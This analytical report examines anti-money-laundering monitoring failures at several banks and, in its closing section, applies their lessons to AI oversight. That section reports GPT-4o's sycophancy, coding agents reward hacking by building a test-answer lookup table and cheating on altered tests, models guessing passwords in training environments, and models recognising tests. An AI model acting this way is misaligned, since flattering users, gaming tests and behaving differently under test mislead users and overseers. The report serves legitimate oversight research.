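U.S. Bank's compliance department asked for money for computers and didn't get enough, so it put off upgrades until its software was obsolete. TD paid $37.5 million in 2013, after failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. FinCEN's director criticised the bank's "poorly resourced and trained staff" at the time. In 2016 TD began to develop scenarios for high-risk customers, then stopped for lack of resources. It resumed the work in early 2017 and stopped again, partly because of "cost",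 according to the Department of Justice. TD told the OCC in three successive annual examinations that the scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

The objection is most convincing for U.S. Bank, because no measure misled the managers there. Their own tests showed what the caps missed, and there is no sign that anyone thought a low number of alerts meant the bank was catching more criminals.

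But underfunding doesn't explain why the shortage could last so long. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,500 alerts a month and its staff can review 500. Without a cap, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month and reaches 12,000 after a year. With a cap of 500, there is no backlog. The bank spends the same amount and leaves the same number of cases unexamined either way, but with the cap, managers don't see a figure that gets worse every month.

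TD's spending suggests that such figures influence which shortages a bank spends money to fix. The bank relaxed its flat budget in 2020 and got its backlog of alerts under control. It made no comparable effort for domestic ACH payments, which couldn't add to the backlog because no scenario covered them. Regulators notice backlogs too, so TD may have been responding to regulators rather than to the figure itself.

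More money might not have been enough, either. TD's rule that changes must not increase false positives would still have prevented a fully staffed team from adding the missing countries to its scenarios.

Underfunding, together with concealment at U.S. Bank, therefore explains most of what happened at these three banks. The measures help explain why the failures lasted and which gaps the banks repaired. Underfunding explains very little about the Commonwealth Bank's missing code, because the bank corrected it in less than a month once someone understood the problem.

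### Which Goodhart effects fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a strict definition that helps to separate these cases. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic setup, a "regulator" (anyone who selects by a measure) wants a high value of the goal *G* but can observe only the metric *M*. The regulator therefore accepts every case where *M* reaches some threshold *c*, much as monitoring software raises an alert at a set threshold.

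By this definition, the Commonwealth Bank's code error and Metro's timestamp error were not Goodhart effects, because nobody was optimizing anything. U.S. Bank's alert caps were not Goodhart effects either, because the number of alerts that 30 investigators can review was never a proxy for the amount of crime detected. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect, but none fits all the remaining facts.

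**Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scores also selects cases where the noise happened to be high. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero, then

$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,m,$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the variances of the goal and the noise. If the variances are equal, a customer who scores 6 points above average is on average only 3 points riskier than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, so it must have been present in U.S. Bank's Security Blanket scores. But it can't explain the missed cases. The formula shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, so the top of the list is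 still the best place to start. The bank missed cases because it stopped too soon.

In an **extremal** failure, the metric tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. This can happen because the model was always too simple, but its errors were too small to notice in the ordinary range. It can also happen because conditions change at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low. ING's ranking by percentage change fits this type best. A fivefold rise in an account's activity could well be a useful warning, but the daily limits allowed only the largest multiples through, and those mostly reflect small starting amounts. This is an inference from the system's design, since the prosecutors don't list the accounts ING selected. There is also no evidence that ING checked how well the ranking worked for ordinary multiples.

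A **causal** failure occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A simple example is a teacher who wants pupils to learn but raises their grades by altering them. TD's tuning resembles this, because removing countries from a scenario lowers the number of false positives without improving the design. But altering grades leaves the pupils' knowledge unchanged, while TD's change also reduces what the bank detects.

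This meets the strict definition only if TD's executives mistook fewer false positives for better monitoring. If they wanted cheaper reviews, they got what they wanted. The Department of Justice concludes that they put cost savings first, and the flat budget supports that. But the bank did have too many useless alerts, so some managers may have thought they were improving the system.

A trade-off is **adversarial** when other people respond to the measure to further their own goals. The clearest example is structuring, a response to the $10,000 reporting threshold. TD's launderers fit less exactly because they responded to the bank's permissiveness rather than to a known measure.

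At U.S. Bank, the relationship between the bank and the OCC fits this type better than the caps do. The OCC relied partly on documents to judge the programme, and employees knew it. One employee left the real reason for ending the threshold tests out of the minutes and got a colleague to sign a validation that was not independent. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this a cobra effect, in which an incentive leads people to produce the measured thing without the result it was supposed to indicate. The name comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The OCC's measure failed, while the bank's managers knew the harm the caps were causing.

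### Good reasons for fewer alerts

A large number of alerts is still not desirable, because investigators have limited time and most alerts from rule-based systems are false positives. More alerts also don't help if reviewers miss the suspicious activity in them. Before TD's 2013 penalty, the bank's software raised numerous alerts about the Florida Ponzi scheme, but the bank still failed to report the activity on time.

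Sanctions alerts can delay innocent customers' payments. A mistaken report can also put a customer under official suspicion. This happened to Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, according to a 2004 newspaper report cited in Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006).

Takáts's main concern is that too many reports can hide the useful ones. If a bank reports every transaction, the authorities learn no more about which to investigate than if it had reported none.

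### The crying-wolf model

The model follows a single money transfer, which may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer and receives a signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed, not how suspicious the transfer looked, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. If the government proves laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

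A bank that has monitored a transfer and found it apparently innocent will report it anyway if

$$\beta_0\, I_0\, F > c.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the probability that such a transfer is laundering after all, $I_0$ is the probability that the government finds out whether an unreported transfer was laundering, $F$ is the fine and $c$ is the cost of a report. A large enough fine makes almost any transfer worth reporting.

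In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. It therefore marks 90 laundering transfers and 90 innocent ones as suspicious. Monitoring costs $10 per transfer, and a report costs $100. If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the government investigates half of the reports and one in 82 of the other transfers.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases proved |
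|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About $25,500 to $672,400 | Monitors and reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 45 |
| More than $672,400 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

In all three rows, the government finds out whether 100 transfers are laundering. With selective reports, it can choose them from a group in which half are laundering. With no reports, or with 1,000, it has to choose at random, and only one in ten is laundering. As the fine rises, the number of proved cases first increases and then falls back to where it began. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve, the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

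He proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double both the cost of a report and the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. Less obviously, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates harder and is more likely to discover a missed case, so the same fine has a stronger effect on the bank.

The model gives little support to alert caps. In its best outcome, the bank monitors every transfer and reports selectively. A reporting fee discourages weak reports after someone has examined the evidence. Alert caps prevent that examination, and at U.S. Bank they kept investigators from looking at activity they would often have reported.

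If anything, U.S. Bank, ING and TD behaved more like the bank in the table's first row, for which the threat of a fine was too weak to justify monitoring. TD kept its flat budget even after its 2013 penalty. But these banks came to public attention because they had missed so much, so we can't infer from them whether most banks face fines that are too low or too high.

### Evidence on over-reporting

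Takáts supports the model with American figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks were filing defensively, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

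These trends fit the model but don't prove it. The prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out any report that helped convict someone of a more serious crime, such as drug trafficking. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

Evidence from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after official inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This isn't a direct test of higher fines, because inspections can also lead a bank to repair its monitoring, but it suggests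 that pressure from supervisors can increase the number of useful reports as well as the total.

The effect of a reporting system may also depend on its country. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reports increased and their quality fell in most countries that moved from fixed rules to risk-based reporting, but not in the Netherlands. Dutch prosecutors later found that ING had missed a significant number of signals from 2010 onwards. These failures came too late to explain the earlier Dutch results, but they show why a manageable number of reports isn't enough evidence that banks are choosing the right transactions to report.

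The number of reports filed is also a poor measure of what they contain. TD filed more than 500 currency transaction reports on over $400 million of Da Ying Sze's cash without naming him as the person making the transactions. Those reports would have counted in TD's favour in any tally, but they left out one of the facts the police most needed.

### Recent attempts to cut low-value reports

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued joint guidance meant to reduce unnecessary reports, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025). Under the guidance, a transaction just below $10,000 doesn't require a suspicious activity report for that reason alone, according to Particle News' *Washington moves to pare back low value BSA reporting*. The café owner's $9,400 deposits in the earlier example would not require a report by themselves,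 but the bank would still have to report them if it had reason to suspect that the owner was splitting up a larger sum.

Under the same guidance, banks don't have to carry out a separate review 90 days after a report to see whether the activity has continued. The regulators stressed that the duty to report had not changed, so the guidance doesn't allow banks to block new alerts for 90 days, as U.S. Bank did. Banks also don't have to document a decision not to report. That saves time on obvious false positives, but if ING's employees had left no record of the 49 alerts they dismissed, investigators would have had more trouble discovering how poor the reviews were.

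The 2026 proposals go further in principle. Treasury officials complained that current arrangements too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN wants banks to focus on giving law enforcement "the most highly useful information", and notes that the existing programme rules set no standard of effectiveness. In the full text of the April proposal, FinCEN (2026) says it had already asked for comments on a similar definition in 2020, and that Congress wanted its 2020 reform of the law to bring banks more feedback from law enforcement. That feedback would help banks learn which of their reports were useful, but it wouldn't cover activity they never reported.

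The consultancy K2 Integrity calls the April proposal "a small but meaningful step" and lists changes to the reporting requirements among the further reforms Congress intended. Republican senators have introduced a bill to raise the reporting thresholds.

The proposed focus on serious failures would also lower the expected penalty for an ordinary missed case. In Takáts's model, a lower penalty helps if fear of fines is making banks report too much, but does harm if the threat of a fine is barely enough to make them monitor at all. Morrison Foerster reports that enforcement agencies remain focused on wilful misconduct. That focus would cover U.S. Bank and TD, but both admitted wilful failures only after investigators had obtained internal records showing what their managers knew.

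## Why testing and audit did not correct the failures

Tests and audits sometimes found the problem. U.S. Bank's tests kept finding reportable activity beyond its alert caps until the bank stopped running the tests. TD Bank's auditors, model validators and employees reported gaps that executives left open. Most of the other banks had no check on the part of the system that failed.

| Bank and failure | Check that existed | How the fault came to light | How long it lasted |
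|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank: alert caps | Monthly tests below the threshold, until April 2012 | The bank's own tests, then an OCC examiner's questions in 2014 | About 10 years |
| TD: unmonitored payments | Internal audits, model validation, risk assessments | Staff raised it by 2012, and a regulator learned of it much later | About 13 years for domestic ACH transfers |
| ING: daily limits | None on the alerts that the limits excluded | A criminal investigation that began in 2016 | At least 6 years |
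| Commonwealth Bank: new code | A test at launch and a look at two deposits in 2013 | AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports | Almost 3 years |
| Commonwealth Bank: blank field | None for blank fields | An employee noticed it while writing new rules | 3 to 4 years |
| Metro: timestamp error | A folder of rejected records that nobody had to review | Staff found it while testing an upgrade to another system | About 3 years |
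| Starling: sanctions filter | No formal test | Compliance staff reviewed all sanctions screening | About 5½ years |

A fault lasts until someone notices it and the bank fixes it. Starling corrected its filter, the Commonwealth Bank corrected its reporting program, and Metro corrected its data feed, each within about three months of staff finding the cause. Earlier detection would have helped these banks a great deal.

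Earlier detection would have done little for U.S. Bank, which kept its caps for more than four years after the anti-money-laundering officer sent his superior the test results. TD was still not monitoring domestic ACH transfers in early 2024, about 12 years after staff first proposed scenarios for them. The Commonwealth Bank was slow at both detection and repair, taking 20 months to notice its blank fields and at least another 16 to finish fixing them.

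Routine checks detected none of the faults in data or settings. People discovered them through unrelated work, a one-off review or an outsider's question, so the faults could easily have lasted longer.

### Why a bank might stop a test that works

In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the cases in U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests led to a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer had already written in December 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to investigate more alerts.

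A test that finds missed cases gives a bank a reason to hire investigators. If the bank won't hire them, further tests only add to the written evidence that it knew about the missed cases, so worse results make it more tempted to stop testing.

U.S. Bank later had to search much more extensively for the same information, in look-back reviews that covered 1.7 billion customer account transactions, 650,000 money transfers and 250,000 transactions in its cash services.

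The bank also neglected warnings from its own branches. A consultant examined a sample of the forms that employees had filled out about money transfers by non-customers, and concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 suspicious activity reports between June 2009 and December 2011 because it didn't review the forms. Employees had already noticed something odd in these cases, so better software would not have helped.

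### Testing a rule and testing its purpose

An employee can test a rule as written by giving it a transaction that meets its conditions and checking that an alert appears. But to find out whether the rule serves its purpose, the employee has to start outside the system, with something the bank is supposed to catch.

The Commonwealth Bank's reporting program would have passed the first kind of test throughout. But if an employee had deposited A$12,000 in cash at one of the machines in 2014 and looked for the report ten business days later, they would almost certainly have found none. The analyst who checked two real deposits in 2013 had evidence of this kind, but he judged the program by its list of codes.

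NatWest, a large British bank, had a similar fault. A system that fed its monitoring software labelled some cash deposits as cheques, so the software applied its less strict cheque rules to them, according to *Metro Bank’s £16m AML penalty* (Bushnell, 2024). Bushnell, a barrister, worked on the FCA's prosecution of NatWest. The cash and cheque rules could both have passed a test as written.

U.S. Bank made an error of this sort in its currency transaction reports. Between July 2014 and May 2015 it filed about 5,000 reports that named another bank, for which it was handling cash, instead of the businesses and credit unions the cash came from. A count of the reports would have looked normal, but FinCEN points out that a search for one of the money services businesses by name would have found nothing. The bank had entered those businesses' correct tax numbers, so it could have caught the error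 by checking the names against them.

A monitoring system is easy to test when the tester knows whether a transaction should raise an alert, as with a large cash deposit. A tester can also simulate a known laundering method, such as the many small Zelle payments that worried TD's staff, and see whether it raises an alert. To find methods the tester hasn't thought of, the bank still has to sample customers whose activity raised no alert.

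### What US supervisors asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the main American standard for such testing until 2026. It built on an OCC bulletin from 2000, which the OCC had cited in 2008 when it criticised U.S. Bank for not validating its software. The 2011 guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

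Under this guidance, a bank should compare a model's results with actual outcomes and act if the model performs poorly. It should also check that input data stay accurate and complete, control changes to the code, and review each model at least once a year.

The people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. At U.S. Bank the incentives were wrong, because the manager of the software in effect validated it himself. TD's validators were competent enough to criticise the bank's tuning, but they evidently had too little influence, since the bank fell years behind on many of its scenario reviews.

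The guidance also warns that users of a model are less likely to question results that favour them. In a monitoring department, analysts complain about false positives because they take time to review, but a missed case adds nothing to their work. A bank that relies on users' complaints will therefore hear mostly about thresholds that are too low.

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, explains how the guidance relates to money-laundering systems. It describes periodic tests of thresholds and independent validation of the whole monitoring system as prudent. It also acknowledges that banks often lack information about outcomes and that most models of this kind put more weight on coverage than on efficiency. TD reversed that priority with its rule against changes that raised false positives.

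But the statement stressed that the guidance was not binding, and that simple tools might not count as models. These included reports that flag transactions above a certain value and systems that add up cash for currency transaction reports. An American equivalent of the Commonwealth Bank's reporting program would probably have fallen outside the model guidance, although the statement said banks should manage risk soundly whatever they called their systems.

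### The 2026 replacement

US supervisors replaced both documents on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also a joint document with the OCC and the FDIC, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of effective challenge and still expects validation, usually before a bank first uses a model. But it has no minimum of one review a year. (In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require annual validation.)

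The new definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes fixed rules unless statistical, economic or financial theories underpin their design or use, so many ordinary monitoring scenarios may fall outside it. The definition could arguably cover a threshold that a bank chose by statistical analysis but exclude an arbitrary one, which needs more checking. The guidance still applies to conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores alerts, but not to generative AI or AI agents. It leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for whatever it excludes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

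The 2026 guidance also says that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner today could not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, as the OCC did with U.S. Bank in 2008. This matters less than it may seem, because U.S. Bank ignored the criticism for years and supervisors can still act if a poorly managed model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In 2018 FinCEN treated the missing independent validation as part of U.S. Bank's failure to run the programme the law required.

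### New York's binding rule

New York went further with its Part 504 regulation. The state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) proposed it on 1 December 2015 and published the final version on 30 June 2016. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), Part 504 set out the details of a monitoring programme more fully than federal law ever had.

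The rule took effect in 2017. It covers state-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed check cashers and money transmitters. It does not cover U.S. Bank or TD's American bank because they have federal charters.

The rule, in Justia's copy current to March 2024, requires a bank to set thresholds "designed to detect potential money laundering" and keep analysing whether they are still relevant. The bank must also identify every source of relevant data, make sure the data is transferred completely and accurately to the monitoring system, test the system from end to end, including how it codes transactions, and fund the programme adequately. There is no sign of an amendment in 2025 or 2026.

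| | Federal guidance, 2011 and 2021 | Federal guidance, 2026 | Part 504 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Test them periodically and act on poor results | Compare results with outcomes and consider adjustments | Design them to detect crime and keep analysing them |
| Data | Verify that inputs stay accurate and complete | Assess the quality and relevance of data | Identify all sources and ensure complete transfer |
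| Independence | Validators should have no stake in the result | Reviewers should be independent enough to stay objective | Requires qualified people but doesn't mention independence |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Binding on the firms it covers |

The proposed version of NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* would have forbidden a bank to change its programme because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts". That closely describes what U.S. Bank had done. The final version dropped the ban and instead required banks to document any part of the programme that needs material improvement, along with the planned repairs, and to keep the records available for inspection.

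A ban on acting from a particular motive is hard to enforce, because a bank can record a different motive, as U.S. Bank did when it ended its threshold tests. A duty to keep records similarly works only if the bank writes down what it knows. Still, the ban would have made it clear to staff that setting the number of alerts to match staffing was illegal, and employees who objected could have cited it.

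NYDFS also softened the annual certification. The proposal would have required the chief compliance officer to certify compliance, and it mentioned criminal penalties for a false statement. Under the final rule, the board or senior officers confirm compliance to the best of their knowledge, and its enforcement section no longer mentions criminal penalties.

### Which failures these rules would have exposed

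The American rules didn't govern the systems that failed at ING, the Commonwealth Bank, Metro or Starling, so the comparison is hypothetical for those banks.

ING would clearly have benefited from periodically testing whether its daily limits suited their purpose, because it would have had to examine the excluded alerts, which it never did. Metro would have found its timestamp error soon after the launch if it had checked that every account in its own records had reached the monitoring system. A similar check on the Commonwealth Bank's data would have found the blank account types, provided that it covered individual fields as well as whole records.

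It is less certain that Part 504's tests would have caught the Commonwealth Bank's error with a new transaction code, although the error was simple. Part 504 requires tests before and after a bank introduces its monitoring system, and the bank's program passed its test at launch. The bank added the new code six months later to correct online banking, and few people would have seen that as a change to the reporting program. The New York proposal had also required "periodic testing", which could have caught the error, but NYDFS deleted those words from the final rule. The final rule still required banks to keep analysing their monitoring rules, but this would have helped only if someone had thought to check whether the list of codes was still complete.

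A lenient reviewer might also have approved Starling's filter. Part 504 requires a bank to evaluate whether its sanctions list and settings match its risks, and a bank with British customers could have argued that a list limited to names with British connections matched its risks. But a proper evaluation would have required counting the names left on the list, and 39 out of 3,088 would have been hard to defend.

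To follow the 2011 guidance, TD would have had to list its data sources, which would have corrected the internal assessments that wrongly described ACH transfers as covered. Executives who had already heard about the gap would have learned little from the list. At U.S. Bank, an independent validator would probably have found the caps and reported them to people outside the compliance department. The guidance also told banks to act on poor results, but U.S. Bank stopped its threshold tests in April 2012, a year after it came out.

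### What enforcement cases cannot show

These cases don't show how often banks' monitoring fails or how often testing prevents a failure, because regulators publish cases about the failures they find. If a bank's own test catches a wrong setting within a week, the bank usually corrects it and the public never hears about it. The public also doesn't hear about faults that nobody has found.

Suppose that *N* faults arise in a country's banks, that the banks' own tests quickly catch a share *q* of them, and that regulators eventually find a share *d* of the rest. Then

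$$\text{published cases}=N(1-q)\,d.$$

Published cases don't show how often testing works, because they include only the faults that banks failed to catch. For example, two countries might each have 100 faults. In the first, the banks catch 90 and regulators find the other ten. In the second, the banks catch none and regulators find ten, leaving 90 undiscovered. Both countries publish ten cases in which testing failed for years, even though testing caught 90% of the faults in the first country and none in the second.

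New cases keep appearing. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that US regulators fined American Express $350 million in October 2026 over findings that included alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about ten years. A list of fines compiled a month earlier would have omitted these failures, although they had gone on longer than most of those at the six banks.

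Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become enforcement cases. Prosecutors can prove a deliberate decision more easily if someone wrote it down, and police investigations tend to lead to banks that handled large sums for known criminals. A small, badly designed threshold that nobody discussed is unlikely to lead to a fine.

A group of cases can still show that a fault recurs. Bushnell notes that within about three years the FCA criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander as well as Metro. HSBC had failed to check that the data entering its system were complete and accurate. NatWest and HSBC are old banks, so faults in data feeds are not confined to new, fast-growing banks. Bushnell concludes that the whole industry appears to have similar blind spots, which may be true, but four banks that a regulator chose to pursue can't establish it.

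To estimate a failure rate, a regulator would have to test a random sample of banks, including some it had no reason to suspect. The FCA's tests of sanctions screening at many kinds of firm come closer to this than a list of fines does, but they only measure whether the software recognises names the tester already knows it should catch.

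## What the cases imply for overseeing AI systems

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's short statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback and put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company wrote both within days of the withdrawal and published no test scores, so outsiders can't check how much each cause contributed.

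### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

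An invented example shows how this can happen. The total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback.

| Invented example | Primary signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 10% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the candid one once feedback counts for more than a third of the total, although nobody has decided to reward flattery. The real update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

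The combined update also did generally well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training, and flattery would have raised the model's scores in both. The Commonwealth Bank made a similar mistake when it treated the reports its monitoring produced as evidence that the monitoring worked.

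Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The launch process had no evaluation for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, discourages flattery. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

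Training a model on thumbs-up ratings is a clearer case of proxy optimization than most of the bank failures. A thumbs-up is some evidence that an answer was helpful, but it became weaker evidence when the model was trained on it. The managers at U.S. Bank, by contrast, knew that their alert caps were missing suspicious transactions.

### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the job

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Researchers often study it in coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise programs) because automated tests provide a clear score.

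*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, checked the same features in combination and required nothing beyond the specification. The reward hacking gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

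| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in place of a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine but incomplete C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The first program in the table is a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs and wrote software that looked up the right output for each test. It had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run, but a search program chose among the agent's attempts by their scores on the visible tests and picked the lookup table. A bank that chose its threshold by precision alone would make the same kind of mistake.

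Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, as with the database, a program's features each worked alone but failed in combination. Zhao and colleagues count that as reward hacking but don't consider it deliberate. Some of these failures may occur simply because the tasks are hard. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points. A gap therefore shows that the visible score is misleading but doesn't identify the cause.

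*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from inability by using tests altered to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer is 2. An agent that follows the instructions must fail such a test, so every pass is a form of cheating. In the main experiments, the researchers told agents to stop and report any flawed test. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those in a comparable set of short programming puzzles.

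Stricter wording in the instructions also cut GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of puzzles from 92% to 1%. In a set of software projects, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand a faulty task to a person, though this helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a cheating rate depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model.

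*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models cheated more, except among Anthropic's models.

Similar problems occur in the training of commercial models. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on simulated computers. According to its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, some of these showed a login screen but gave the model no password, so a model could earn a reward by guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on other simulated computers without this fault in their training, and every model tried to get past the login screen in every run. An audit found that around half of the environments for this kind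 of training rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them.

The same document reports an improvement in coding. In one large group of training tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But another Claude model identified the cheating, so these figures leave out any cheating that model missed, much as a bank's count of reports leaves out the cases it missed.

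### Where the comparison with banks holds

OpenAI, the designers of coding tests and TD Bank's executives could each see a measure improve while something they weren't measuring got worse. The measure was users' approval at OpenAI, the share of visible tests passed for the coding agents, and the number of false positives or the budget at TD.

The people judging these systems couldn't see the failures in the ordinary results. A lookup table of expected answers passes the visible tests without solving the general problem. Similarly, ING's staff could finish their daily queue without seeing the alerts that the system's alert limits had excluded.

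The evidence about pressure is weaker. Internal documents show that U.S. Bank, ING and TD limited detection to save money or work, while OpenAI mentions no deadline or budget, only good figures and a choice to launch. Still, anyone who wants to delay an update faces the same difficulty as the compliance managers who asked for more investigators. The downside is immediate, while the benefit may be a failure that never happens, and few people get credit for that.

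### Where it breaks

People chose the alert caps at U.S. Bank and the excluded payments at TD, so investigators could ask who made each decision and what they knew. A coding agent built a lookup table without being asked to, although people chose the tests and the rule for picking the best program. An investigator would find no memo ordering that shortcut, and would learn more from the tests and the agent's record of its work.

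AI systems also change faster than banks' monitoring systems. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, whereas TD went about seven years without adding a monitoring scenario. A test of a bank's threshold can stay informative for years if the bank's customers don't change much, but a test of an AI model may be out of date after the next update. However, OpenAI could restore the old model in about 24 hours, while the Commonwealth Bank took more than a year to finish filling in its blank account types.

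A more serious difference is that a model may recognise a test. A bank's monitoring rules treat a dummy customer like any other, although its staff may behave differently when an examiner visits. During training, Mythos 5.1 often wrote about how a grader would judge its work, even when its instructions mentioned no grader. This happened in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't think it led to cheating in most of those cases. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

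The research group Apollo Research said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, often recognised tests. Low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, Apollo said, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

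The GPT-4o failure was also easier to detect than the banks' failures. Users could see the flattery, and OpenAI understood within two days that something was wrong. A bank's customers can't see missed laundering, and the launderers have no reason to report it. The bank cases are therefore a better guide to AI failures that users can't notice, such as a hidden flaw in a large program, than to those they notice at once.

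### Reviewing random cases that the monitor passed

Developers use monitoring software, often another AI model, to check an AI system's work and flag some of it for human review. If people review only the flagged cases, their records will have selective labels, as a bank's do. The most direct remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases the monitor passed.

Suppose a monitor passes 15,000 cases in a month, and reviewers examine 150 of them at random and find no failures. If a share *p* of the passed cases are failures, the probability of drawing none is about $(1-p)^{150}$. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 5%:

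$$(1-p)^{150}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/150}\approx 2\%.$$

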